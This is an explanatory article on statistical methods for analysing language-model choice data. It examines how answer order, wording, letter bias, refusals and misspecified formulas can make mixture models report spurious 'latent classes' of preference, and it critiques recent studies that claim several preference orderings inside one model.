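# Spurious latent classes in language-model choice data: how answer order, wording, refusals and sampling can imitate separate preferences

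## What does a mixture model look for in a language model's answers?

A large language model is a program that continues a text. It computes a probability for every possible next piece of text and then draws one at random according to those probabilities, so it can give different answers to the same question. Researchers who want to know what a model prefers therefore give it the same choice many times and count how often it picks each option.

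Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this with 500 short descriptions of possible events, from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. Each prompt labelled two descriptions "Option A" and "Option B" and allowed only "A" or "B" as a reply. The study showed the language model each pair it tested twenty times, ten times in each order. Because 500 descriptions make 124,750 possible pairs, the default procedure tested only about 9,000 and used a statistical model to predict the rest. This kind of prompt is called a forced choice. Choice data record which option the language model picked, along with the exact prompt, the option order and the sampling settings.

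The favoured option in a pair does not always win all twenty times, and the winning rates across many pairs do not always fit one ranking. A mixture model can account for this by treating the answers as coming from several unobserved sources, each with its own leanings. But answer order, wording, refusals and random sampling can make two sources fit the answers better than one even when the language model has only one set of preferences, or none. A better fit is therefore not enough to show that the language model contains two sets of preferences, or two subagents, meaning parts of a system that have stable preferences of their own and influence what the whole system does.

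### From choices to scores

The usual starting point is the Bradley–Terry model. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo, who introduced it in 1929 to measure "playing strengths", and to Bradley and Terry, who gave it its formal statement in 1952. Every option i gets a score u_i, and the chance of picking A over B depends only on the difference between the two scores, the utility gap:

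p(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap)), where gap = u_A − u_B

A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Adding ten to every score doesn't change these percentages, so the zero point is arbitrary, and statisticians usually set it by making the scores sum to zero.

Fifty options form 1,225 pairs, each of which could in principle have a winning rate unrelated to the others, but the Bradley–Terry model describes them all with 49 free numbers. This is possible because the gaps between scores add up. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the model implies that A beats C 88% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the related Thurstonian model, which replaces the logistic curve with a normal one and gives each option its own amount of noise. Both models use one list of typical scores and treat whatever the list fails to predict as noise.

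A mixture of Bradley–Terry models has several lists. Class k has its own scores and a weight π_k, its share of the total, and the weights sum to one:

p(A over B) = Σ_k π_k × 1 / (1 + exp(−gap_k))

Statisticians call such a source a latent class because the records don't show which class each answer came from. The analyst has to infer the scores, the weights and the memberships from the answers alone.

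### Sorting one conversation

Suppose a researcher asks a language model the same question, A or B, four times in each of many conversations, and the conversations come from two equally common classes. The model picks A with probability 0.8 in the first class, a utility gap of 1.39, and with probability 0.2 in the second, a gap of −1.39. If one conversation contains three A answers and one B, which class does it belong to?

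The first class produces that run of answers with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.1024, and the second with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.0064. Because the classes are equally common, the conversation belongs to the first with probability 0.1024 / (0.1024 + 0.0064), or about 0.94. Working with odds is quicker, because each A multiplies the odds in favour of the first class by four and each B divides them by four. Starting from even odds, three A answers and one B give odds of 16 to 1. If the classes had unequal weights, the starting odds would not be even.

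In real data, nobody knows the 0.8 and the 0.2 beforehand. A common fitting procedure starts from guesses, sorts the conversations as above, re-estimates the scores from the result, and repeats until the scores barely change. The procedure does not depend on how the language model works inside.

Multiplying the four probabilities together assumes local independence, which means that within a class, knowing one answer doesn't help predict another. Across the whole set of conversations, the answers are not independent. After one A, the next answer in the same conversation is A with probability 0.68 instead of 0.5, because the first A makes the first class more likely. Since a mixture model assumes local independence, it attributes all of the extra agreement to class membership, even if the answers agree for some other reason.

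If each conversation contains only one answer, two equally common classes that choose A 80% and 20% of the time give an overall share of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. A single chooser who is indifferent between A and B also gives 50% A, so no number of such answers can distinguish the two cases. With four answers per conversation, relatively few conversations are enough to distinguish them, because all four answers agree in 41% of conversations under the two classes and in 12.5% under the indifferent chooser.

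More options help, up to a point. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, took the hard case, in which every comparison may come from a different class and nobody knows which comparisons belong together. They proved that the winning rates of all pairs still determine a two-class Bradley–Terry mixture when there are at least five options, apart from exceptional score values that make up a set of measure zero. Counting gives a feel for why five is the number. With n options, two classes have 2n − 1 unknowns: n − 1 scores each, and one weight. Four options yield six winning rates for seven unknowns, while five options yield ten for nine. (The count is no proof; the actual argument needed algebraic geometry and a computer algebra system.)

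This theorem calls for caution because it assumes exact winning rates, which would require unlimited data, and classes that each follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. The evidence for two classes is also less direct than in the four-answer conversations, where anyone could count the agreements. Here the evidence is only that one logistic curve cannot fit the winning rates, and a single preference with a differently shaped curve may cause the same misfit. Fang and colleagues add that in exceptional cases different scores produce identical winning rates, and that much remains unresolved beyond the two-class result.

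### What counts as a respondent

The unit of membership is whatever the analyst assumes belongs to one class throughout. In research on people, this unit is easy to choose. *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), for example, assigns each user to one cluster, gives everyone in a cluster the same Bradley–Terry scores, and lets each user answer many comparisons.

A person and their tastes persist from one question to the next, so it makes sense to ask which cluster the person is in.

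Separate calls to a language model use the same trained weights, but a later call has no access to earlier ones, so a class that lasts longer than one answer needs something to link the answers. A conversation could link them, because the model's earlier answers are part of its input, although a simple tendency to repeat earlier answers would carry over in the same way. Answers could also share a class because they use the same prompt template, the fixed wording into which researchers insert the options, but that class might only be a reaction to the wording. Alternatively, the analyst can give each answer its own class, as *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) does by drawing a new class for every comparison.

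The choice of what counts as one respondent affects whether the same records are evidence of separate classes. Four hundred answers to one question, half of them A, are no evidence of classes if each answer counts as its own respondent, but they may be strong evidence if they came from a hundred conversations of four answers each and each conversation counts as one respondent.

Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) chose not to fit classes at all. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, they asked language models to choose between hotel rooms on a user's behalf. They paired 480 rooms, which differed in price, view, floor and four other attributes, into 240 dilemmas, and used the choices to estimate how much extra a model would pay for, say, a harbour view. Economists who study people often use a mixed logit for this, a model in which the importance of price or view varies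 from person to person. Reusens and colleagues called it "not conceptually warranted" here because they fitted each language model separately and held the prompt set-up constant. Every answer was therefore a draw from one distribution, and variation between answers was sampling noise rather than evidence of lasting differences between choosers.

Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026) write in a companion paper, *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, that people differ in income, taste and experience, and that early evidence suggests language models choose more uniformly than people do. Differences in income or upbringing cannot explain why two calls with the same prompt and settings give different answers.

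The objection seems right about respondents but less decisive about classes. One model setting is not a population, so a mixed logit should not treat each call as a separate person. But a single distribution can itself be a mixture. If something like a coin toss at the start of each call determined which of two score lists applied, every answer would still be an independent draw from one distribution, as Reusens and colleagues require. Their data could hardly reveal such a mixture, because they put each dilemma to a model only once in each order and ran the main experiments at a sampling temperature of zero, where a model takes its most probable answer almost every time. "Sampling noise" is also a poor name for the variation that remains at that temperature, which they later attribute to unobserved differences between the dilemmas. Anyone who does fit classes still needs to say what persists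 and for how long.

### From class to subagent

Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, modelled a single chooser as several agents. The example was an agent that will not trade pepperoni pizza for mushroom, or mushroom for pepperoni. No single utility function over toppings describes this agent, but a committee of two does if one member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and each can veto a trade. Wentworth argued that a committee with vetoes can represent any preferences that contain no cycles, and took this as theoretical support for the idea that people have internal subagents.

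Four years later he withdrew part of the argument. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) argues that the members of such a committee can do better by agreeing in advance to give up some of their vetoes, and that these agreements push the committee towards a single utility function.

Neither essay gives much support to reading latent classes as subagents. Wentworth's committee explains why an agent might be reluctant to give up what it already has, but a language model making a forced choice in a fresh call has nothing to give up. The 2019 argument also left out uncertainty, whereas choice data consist of probabilities. A reader objected at the time that people who speak of subagents in the mind mean something more substantial than incomplete preferences. The reply distinguished a brain built out of subagents from one that only behaves as if it were, and choice data are direct evidence only about behaviour.

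The mixture formula more closely matches the theory that Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) present in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. They treat each subagent as a probability distribution over outcomes and compare two ways of combining them. Linear pooling takes the weighted average of the probabilities, which is what a mixture model does. Lee and colleagues liken it to a random dictatorship, in which one member, drawn according to its weight, decides alone. They proved that if each subagent values outcomes by the logarithm of its own probabilities, no member can gain from joining a linear pool unless another loses. They built their theory on logarithmic pooling instead, which multiplies the members' probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight, and rescales the result.

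For a choice between two options, logarithmic pooling averages the subagents' utility gaps. If two equally weighted subagents have gaps of 3 in favour of A and 1 in favour of B, pooling makes them act like one Bradley–Terry chooser with a gap of 1 in favour of A, which picks A 73% of the time. If they took turns at random, they would pick A 61% of the time. The averaging works for every pair of options at once, so the pooled subagents have a single list of scores, and a mixture model would correctly report one class however many subagents there were. Mixture models can therefore detect subagents that take turns, but not subagents that pool their preferences this way in every answer.

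They can also report too many. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, asked how many orderings it takes to explain a chooser's picks of one item from each possible menu, if a different ordering may apply to each menu. With N items, N − 1 orderings are always enough, but Kalai and colleagues concluded that an explanation means less the more orderings it uses. In one of their cases, a guest always takes the second-largest slice of cake. The guest has one ordering, by size, and one habit. With sixteen slices, an analyst who sees only the choices and does not know about the habit needs four orderings to explain them.

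The counterpart of those extra orderings in choice data is a spurious class, a latent class that improves the fit but reflects how researchers asked or modelled the questions, not a separate preference. For example, suppose a language model in the four-answer conversations has no preference between A and B. It gives its first answer at random, then repeats that answer three times in four at each later question. The table compares this model with the two classes from the worked example and with a chooser that picks at random every time.

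| A answers out of four | Two classes (0.8 and 0.2) | No preference, repeats first answer | No preference, no repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.6% | 21.1% | 6.3% |
| 1 | 21.8% | 21.9% | 25.0% |
| 2 | 15.4% | 14.1% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 21.8% | 21.9% | 25.0% |
| 4 | 20.6% | 21.1% | 6.3% |

With only these totals, an analyst would need thousands of conversations to tell the first two columns apart, and a two-class model would fit the repeating chooser very well. The sequence of answers makes them easier to distinguish. If there are two classes, any two answers in a conversation agree 68% of the time. With the repeating chooser, the first and second answers agree 75% of the time, but the second and third agree only 62.5% of the time.

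## Has anyone found several preference orderings inside one language model?

In 2026 Chawla and colleagues fitted mixture models to the choices of seven language models and concluded that several internally consistent rankings often describe one language model better than a single ranking does. They suggest this may come from training, because the training text comes from millions of authors with incompatible values, and the annotators whose feedback shapes the finished model may also disagree. They call this a "parliament of thoughts", but a footnote explains that by preferences they mean only that a language model behaves as if preference orderings had generated its answers. They make no claim about the mechanism.

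### Fifty items and four questions

Chawla and colleagues gave the seven language models four tasks, each with 50 items. The models have 7 to 35 billion parameters and are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Two of the tasks call for a judgement. In one, the model chooses the funnier of two jokes, and in the other, it chooses which of two people a driverless car should sacrifice. The people come from the Moral Machine, an earlier experiment that collected human answers to such dilemmas, and each item combines a type of person with a crossing signal. The remaining tasks have right answers. The model chooses which of two US cities has the larger population in one, and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life in the other.

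The researchers showed every language model all 1,225 pairs. For each task, they worded the question in two ways and used each wording with and without a role to play (a professional comedian, for the jokes). They used these four versions in both presentation orders and sampled all eight combinations equally often. They labelled the options with randomly drawn letters instead of the usual "A" and "B". For language models that reason in writing before answering, the researchers counted only the final choice. They discarded any answer that named neither label.

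### A test for a single ranking

Before looking for classes, the researchers tested whether one ranking could account for the choices. They used strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if A wins at least half of its comparisons with B, and B wins at least half of its comparisons with C, then A must beat C at least as often as the higher of those two win rates. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, A must beat C at least 70% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model always satisfies this rule because the utility gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C. So does every other model that gives each option one score and adds independent noise from the same distribution to each.

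For each language model and task, Chawla and colleagues ranked the 50 items by average winning rate. In each of the 19,600 triples, they then measured how far the top item's winning rate over the bottom item fell short of the rule. To find out how much shortfall would arise by chance from a limited number of answers, they fitted a rising curve that predicts each winning rate from the difference between the two items' averages, and simulated 1,000 data sets from it. The real shortfall exceeded the simulated ones in nearly every case. In one triple, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

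The excess persisted when they repeated the test separately for each of the eight combinations of prompt and order. Its typical size ranged from about 9 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine to 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. Even the 0.02-point excess was statistically significant, so significance is a poor guide here to how badly a single ranking fits. Holding the order fixed does not necessarily remove the influence of order.

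The researchers conclude that no single ordering with independent, identically distributed noise can produce these choices. The noise condition matters because the strong rule can fail while one ranking still holds, as Singh and Davidov (2024) show in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*. Chawla and colleagues adapted their work for the test. In one case from Singh and Davidov's example, the first item beats the second by a margin of 2 and the second beats the third by 2, but the first beats the third by only 1. The ranking is still first, second, third. The average shortfall does not separate such cases from true cycles like the one involving the athlete.

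A triple of snacks shows how ambiguous a violation can be. In a human experiment that Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, reanalysed, people picked KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks only 61% of the time, where the strong rule requires at least 84%. Mixed tastes can explain this exactly:

- 58% of people rank KitKat first, then M&M's, then fruit snacks.
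- 23% rank fruit snacks first, then KitKat, then M&M's.
- 16% rank fruit snacks first, then M&M's, then KitKat.
- 3% rank KitKat first, then fruit snacks, then M&M's.

But everyone could also share the first of these rankings and find chocolate harder to compare with fruit than with other chocolate. Then there is only one preference, and the extra randomness comes from the pair being compared.

Some choice patterns can distinguish a mixture of rankings from a single ranking with difficult comparisons. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time, and A beats C 60% of the time. In any mixture of rankings, at most 10% of the weight puts B above A and at most 10% puts C above B. At least 80% must therefore rank A above B above C, so A would have to beat C at least 80% of the time. No mixture gives 60%, but a single ranking can if A and C are difficult to compare. If the three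 rates are instead two thirds, two thirds and one third, no single ranking produces them, but three equally common rankings can. Si found that mixed tastes explained two human data sets better than difficult comparisons did. That is good evidence that mixtures can be real among people, whose tastes differ, but it is hard to apply to repeated calls to one language model.

Noise can also differ from option to option. The Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted allows for this, although Chawla and colleagues cite it as an example of the single-ranking approach that their test rejects. Suppose three options have typical scores of 2, 1 and 0, and their noise has standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 3. The first then beats the second 92% of the time, and the second beats the third 63% of the time, but the first beats the third only 74% of the time. That is 18 points below the 92% that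 the strong rule requires, even though there is only one list of typical scores.

Noise with other distributions can even produce cycles. Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, give the example of Efron's dice, four dice with unusual numbers on their faces. Each die beats the next one two thirds of the time, and the last beats the first equally often. Each die represents an option whose score varies from one comparison to the next, independently of the others, and nothing in the example represents a second set of preferences.

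Failing the strong rule is also common. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) describes the rule as a very demanding condition that most models of random choice do not satisfy and that numerous experiments have refuted. The test therefore gives good grounds for rejecting the plain Bradley–Terry model, but not for favouring several rankings over one ranking with uneven noise. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot distinguish correlated noise from separate classes without an explicit model of how noise is correlated between comparisons.

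### Counting the classes

Their mixture model adds a coin toss to the Bradley–Terry formula, because language models often refuse hard choices and sometimes state that they are picking at random. Within class k, the chance of picking A over B is

p_k(A over B) = α_k / 2 + (1 − α_k) × 1 / (1 + exp(−gap_k))

Each class k has its own scores and its own α_k, the probability that an answer is a fair coin toss instead of following the usual formula. If α_k is 0.2 and the utility gap is 2, A wins 80% of the time instead of 88%. At that α_k, A cannot win more than 90% of the time, however large the gap. The fit allows at most five classes and starts from an assumption that favours few, so classes that contribute little can shrink towards a weight of zero.

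Since a class with a weight of 1% hardly counts as a whole class, the researchers report an effective component count, where "component" means latent class:

effective count = exp(−Σ_k π_k × ln π_k)

Two equally common classes give a count of 2, and a split of 90% to 10% gives 1.4. The human answers to the Moral Machine have class weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, which give a count of about 2.6. The table shows the count for each task.

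| Source of answers | Moral Machine | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |
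| Humans | 2.57 | – | – | – |

*The fitting procedure converged poorly.

The Moral Machine results are the most suggestive. Gemma 4 31B has a single ranking, in which it spares children and pregnant women and sacrifices executives and criminals. The largest human class has a similar ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.68. The next largest spares doctors and executives over children and pregnant women, and the smallest has a ranking unrelated to Gemma 4's. These human classes are easier to describe than the two main classes of Gemma 3 12B, one of which spares pregnant women but sacrifices a child in a stroller.

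The human answers came from many different people, so several classes are expected. It is more surprising that four of the seven language models have higher counts than the human group. Either a single model really holds more moral orderings than a large group of people, or something other than moral orderings also raises the count.

The class counts also fit poorly with the results of the transitivity test. On half-lives, OLMo 3 7B has one of the largest excess shortfalls in the study, nearly 8 points, yet the mixture model finds only one class. On city populations, DeepSeek-R1 14B has an excess of less than 2 points but about three classes. If a mixture of rankings were the main cause of the intransitivity, the two measures should be more closely correlated. The fitting procedure may have missed some classes in OLMo's answers, but uneven noise is at least as good an explanation.

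Chawla and colleagues also compared classes across language models. Qwen 3.6 35B and GPT-OSS 20B rank the people in the Moral Machine similarly overall, although some of their classes disagree. DeepSeek-R1 14B and GPT-OSS 20B have dissimilar overall rankings but share some classes. The researchers conclude that one overall ranking can hide both differences and similarities. Averages in general can do this, but the particular hidden similarities are only as trustworthy as the classes used to find them.

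These are also small language models by late-2026 standards. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 language models and found that preferences become stronger and more coherent as capability increases. Mazeika and colleagues had earlier found that preferences become more transitive with scale. Gemma 4 31B fits this trend on three of the four tasks, where it has one class, but not on jokes, where its count is 3.12. The high counts for the weaker models may not carry over to more capable ones.

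### Tasks with a right answer

City populations can serve as a negative control, a test case in which no separate preferences can exist, because the cities have one true order. Chawla and colleagues took that order from 2023 census estimates and left out cities whose populations were within 3,000 of another on the list. A language model that ranks Denver above Chicago is making a factual error rather than expressing a preference. Four of the seven language models nevertheless had more than two effective classes, and OLMo 3 7B had 4.86.

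Half-lives give similar results, with four language models showing about two classes or more. The average count across the seven models is 2.3 on city populations and 2.4 on half-lives, compared with 2.0 on jokes and 2.8 on the Moral Machine. So a count of two or three classes is common on questions where values have no role.

Chawla and colleagues traced some of the extra classes to particular cities. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States, but it ranks third, almost level with New York, in two of DeepSeek-R1 14B's classes (weights 29% and 12%) and 41st in the largest class. Its scores in different classes lie about 25 units apart, and a gap of 5 is enough for the higher-scoring city to win more than 99% of the time. Of the triples that include Denver, 13.8% break the strong rule, against an average of 5.7% for this task. Qwen 2.5 14B shows the same pattern with Louisville.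 The researchers call these persistent errors about specific items "structured confusion", to distinguish them from uniform noise, but they interpret the classes for the Moral Machine and the jokes as different value systems.

The description of the errors seems right, but several rankings are not needed to explain them. The two classes that overrate Denver have a combined weight of 41%, so the mixture implies that Denver beats most mid-sized cities roughly two times in five, whether they are fairly large or fairly small. A language model that has one ranking of the other cities and guesses about Denver would produce a similar win rate against all of them. The coin toss in the formula cannot represent this guessing because it applies equally to every pair in a class. The mixture model can represent it only by adding classes in which Denver moves up or down. A few such cities could produce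 several classes.

The classes on city populations may not be fitting errors, because a language model might really hold two rankings of cities. DeepSeek-R1 14B overrates Detroit in some classes, for example, and Detroit's metropolitan area is much larger than the city itself, so an answer could depend on which figure the language model recalls. The classes would then be statistically real, but they would not be preferences, and certainly not subagents, since remembering two figures for Detroit involves no stake in the outcome. The control therefore proves only that this method can return several classes without several sets of values. Nothing in the fit itself marks the moral classes as different in kind, and the researchers can make that distinction only from what they already know about the tasks.

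Chawla and colleagues checked whether the extra classes merely overfit the data. They split the pairs randomly into five groups and predicted the win rates in each group from the other four. In most cases the five-class model did as well as or better than a single Bradley–Terry ranking, with or without the coin toss. The gains were largest on the Moral Machine and half-lives, and small or absent on city populations and jokes. They attribute the small gains to the fits for those two tasks being close to a single class, but this is hard to reconcile with OLMo's counts of 4.86 and 3.49.

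The gains on half-lives also weaken the argument from prediction. The mixture captures something regular, since it predicts held-out pairs, but on half-lives that regularity cannot be a difference in values. A language model's uncertainty about an item carries over to the held-out pairs. A fairer comparison would have been with a single ranking that has a separate amount of noise for each item, as in the model of Mazeika and colleagues, but the study did not include one.

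### What stayed fixed and what was pooled

Chawla and colleagues held prompt and order fixed only in the transitivity test; for the mixture model, they pooled the answers from all eight combinations. Suppose a language model picks A over B 90% of the time with the role-playing prompt and 30% of the time with the plain prompt. If both prompts supply equally many answers, the mixture model receives only the combined rate of 60%, so a reaction to wording looks the same as a change of preference.

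The mixture model makes this worse by drawing a new class for every answer, which ignores whether two answers came from the same prompt. For a given pair, it assigns the same class probabilities to every answer in favour of A, whichever prompt or order produced it. All the evidence for classes therefore comes from how the totals for 1,225 pairs fit together. The researchers accept that a more flexible formula could account for influences such as prompt order, and leave this to future work.

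The random letters also don't fully control for letter bias. In the procedure that Chawla and colleagues published, the program draws two letters once for each pair, and each letter stays with its item across all prompts and both orders. If a language model favors certain letters, the total for that pair shifts, and asking again does not cancel the shift. Suppose the true utility gaps are 1 between A and B, 1 between B and C, and 2 between A and C. If the letters add 1 to the A-B gap and subtract 1 from the A-C gap, A beats B 88% of the time but beats C only 73% of the time. This breaks strong stochastic transitivity in each of the eight conditions, though the language model has a single ranking.

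It is not known how strongly these language models favour particular letters. The researchers mention that one could repeat the test with fixed labels, but they concentrated on prompt and order. Such a bias could not easily explain the gains on held-out pairs, because a new pair gets new letters, but it could explain part of the excess in the transitivity test.

Chawla and colleagues tested their fitting procedure on artificial data with one, two, three or five classes. It recovered the scores and weights well when there were few classes and less well when there were five, and it failed when coin tosses dominated the answers. The estimates of 4.89 rankings for DeepSeek on the Moral Machine and 4.86 for OLMo on city populations are unreliable because they are close to the limit of five, where recovery is weakest. The simulations show that the procedure can find classes that exist, and that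 it reports one class when a single Bradley–Terry ranking with coin tosses generated the data. But the artificial data came from the mixture formula itself and did not include a single ranking with uneven noise, which is the case most in doubt. The researchers add that their classes lack independent validation, and suggest looking for matching themes in the written reasoning or matching patterns inside the network.

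### Testing for any mixture at all

Two other studies tested whether choices fit any mixture of rankings, without assuming the Bradley–Terry formula. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, asked ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 to choose between simple gambles. They compared a mixture of rankings with weak stochastic transitivity, which requires only that one ranking agree with the majority choice in every pair. The mixture described the choices better in most cases. Only 11 of 600 tests showed clear violations of either model, all in versions trained to chat or follow instructions.

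Several orderings could explain this result, but a language model with no preference at all would also produce it. If every choice is a coin toss, every winning rate is 50%, which is exactly what an equal mixture of all possible rankings predicts. Song and colleagues scored the models with Bayes factors, which are higher for a hypothesis that makes narrow predictions that turn out correct. With five gambles, only 5% of all possible sets of winning rates fit a mixture of rankings, while 12% satisfy weak transitivity. For coin-toss answers, the Bayes factor in favour of the mixture could therefore approach 20, far above the 3.16 that they counted as substantial evidence. The Bayes factor for weak transitivity would barely increase, because near 50% the majority in each pair is decided by chance. They also pooled the two presentation orders before testing, so a language model that always took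 the first gamble would have scored 50% on every pair as well.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, ran a stricter test on five more recent language models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model had to choose the worse of two moral violations, for example a student copying answers in an exam or a boy throwing rocks at cows. Seven kinds of violation form 21 pairs, and six sets of examples in two presentation orders gave twelve choice sets per model, or 60 in all. The researchers read the probabilities of the two answers directly from the model instead of sampling answers, which avoided sampling error. They then listed all 5,040 possible rankings of the seven violations and computed whether any weighting of them could reproduce the 21 probabilities in each choice set.

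Only 13 of the 60 choice sets passed the test for a mixture of rankings, while 36 fit a single ranking in the weak sense. The mixture test is strict, because mixtures of rankings cover only a tiny part of the possible results and a small deviation causes a failure, so 13 passes are more than random numbers would give. The language models also had to answer without reasoning first. Still, mixtures of Bradley–Terry models, with or without coin tosses, are a special case of mixtures of rankings, so no number of Bradley–Terry classes could exactly reproduce the probabilities for the other 47 choice sets.

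When Wasson and colleagues averaged the twelve choice sets of each language model, four of the five models passed both tests. Gemini had failed the mixture test on each of its twelve sets but passed it on their average. They call this an "aggregation artifact". An average of mixtures is always a mixture, so averaging sets that all fit gives a result that fits, but averaging sets that don't fit can give one too. The same holds for the eight combinations of prompt and order that Chawla and colleagues added together before fitting their classes.

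## Why do mixture models find classes that are not there?

A mixture model can produce too many classes even when researchers keep the prompt and option order fixed. The model assumes that choices within each class follow a formula, such as the Bradley–Terry curve, and fitting adjusts the scores but not the curve's shape. If the real choices depart systematically from that shape, adding a class is often the only way to reduce the error.

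Suppose a language model has one ranking, A above B above C. It picks A over B 80% of the time, B over C 80% of the time, and A over C 85% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first two rates imply that it should pick A over C 94% of the time. With equally many answers for each pair, the best-fitting single set of utilities gives 75%, 75% and 90%, so all three rates are five points off. A mixture of two classes fits all three rates exactly, even though the language model has only one ranking. One class has 71% of the weight and a utility gap of 2.48 between neighbouring options, and the other gives all three options the same utility.

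The extra class is a chooser with no preferences, but the language model may just as well have one ranking and misread some of the questions. The coin toss in the formula of Chawla and colleagues would account for those misreadings and bring the number of classes back to one. It would not help if the curve had a different shape, or if one option were harder to judge than the rest.

### More data, more classes

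Statisticians have long known from experience that a wrong formula inflates the number of classes. Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, turned this into a theorem. They studied a Bayesian analysis, which gives each possible number of classes a prior probability and updates it on the data to get a posterior probability. Their theorem has these conditions:

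- The data are independent draws from a distribution that no finite number of classes reproduces exactly.
- Finite mixtures can nevertheless come as close to that distribution as one likes, and the prior gives some weight to the close ones.
- The formula is well behaved. Similar parameters give similar distributions, each mixture corresponds to only one set of classes and weights, and extreme parameters give extremely flat or extremely peaked distributions.

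The posterior probability of any fixed number of classes, including the true number, then goes to zero as the data grow, so the estimated number of classes never settles. This happens because, with enough data, the posterior concentrates on mixtures very close to the true distribution. For any fixed number of classes, a small region around the true distribution contains no mixture with that many classes or fewer, so more data eventually rule out all such mixtures.

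The effect also appears in samples of ordinary size. Cai and colleagues fitted mixtures of normal curves to between 50 and 10,000 numbers from a single Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal curve. The estimated number of classes kept rising with the sample size, but it settled at one when the data were normal. It also kept rising when only 1% of the data came from a Laplace distribution and the rest from two normal ones. When they analyzed gene activity in mouse brain cells, they found the known number of groups with 100 cells and too many as they added more cells.

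Other kinds of misfit also produce extra classes. *A discomfort-informed adaptive Gibbs sampler for finite mixture models* (2025) tested three fitting methods on 1,000 points that came from four clusters. All three found five, because their formula did not allow the clusters to tilt. *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes* (2026) states more generally that when the formula is wrong, the mixture closest to the data typically does not have the true number of components.

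### How far this carries over to choices between two options

The theorem does not apply directly to a table of pairwise choices. It requires each mixture to correspond to only one set of classes. Fifty options have 1,225 winning rates, and a Bradley–Terry mixture with k classes has 50k − 1 unknowns. With 25 or more classes, there are more unknowns than rates, so different sets of classes can produce the same table. The number of classes needed also cannot grow forever, because by Carathéodory's theorem, a standard result about weighted averages, any table that a mixture can produce needs at most 1,226 classes.

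The theorem's reasoning still applies. If three classes can match the true winning rates even slightly better than two, enough answers will rule out two. As answers accumulate, the number of classes rises until adding more no longer improves the match or the number reaches the analyst's limit. Cai and colleagues proved a version of the theorem for analyses with such a limit, in which the posterior concentrates on the largest number of classes allowed. With Laplace data from two sources and a limit of six, the posterior settled on six.

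This may be what happened in the two fits by Chawla and colleagues that came close to their limit of five classes. But eight of their 28 fits to language models ended with a single class, even though the choices in those eight also broke the Bradley–Terry rule. A wrong formula makes extra classes likely in large samples but does not guarantee them.

### A separate problem with Dirichlet-process mixtures

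Many analysts avoid choosing a number of classes by using a Dirichlet process, a prior that allows infinitely many classes with ever smaller weights. (Chawla and colleagues used a version cut off at five classes.) The analysts then count the clusters, meaning the classes that produced at least one observation. *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components* (Miller and Harrison, 2013) proves that this count does not converge to the true number as the data grow, even when the formula within each class is correct. The proof covers both continuous data and discrete data such as binomial counts.

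A Dirichlet process mixture finds extra clusters because its prior strongly favours uneven divisions of the data and barely penalises moving one observation into a cluster of its own. One observation is also too little evidence to show that its new cluster is unnecessary. The model therefore typically finds a few large clusters and some tiny extra ones. *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency* (Miller and Harrison, 2013) shows that this happens even in the simplest case, where all the data come from one normal distribution. The posterior probability of one cluster goes to zero as the sample grows.

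A prior directly on the number of classes solves this problem, as Miller and Harrison (2015) explain in *Mixture models with a prior on the number of components*, but only if the formula is right. Cai and colleagues proved that a wrong formula makes the class count diverge in this kind of model.

*Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (Chaumeny, van der Molen Moris and colleagues, 2022) uses simulations and gene data to test how much either problem matters in practice. Dirichlet-process mixtures overcounted only slightly, and a suitable summary of the results could often correct this. A wrong formula caused considerable overcounting with both kinds of prior, although the clusters were often still interpretable. The paper also cites newer proofs that the Dirichlet-process count can be consistent if the analyst estimates the setting that controls how readily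 new clusters appear.

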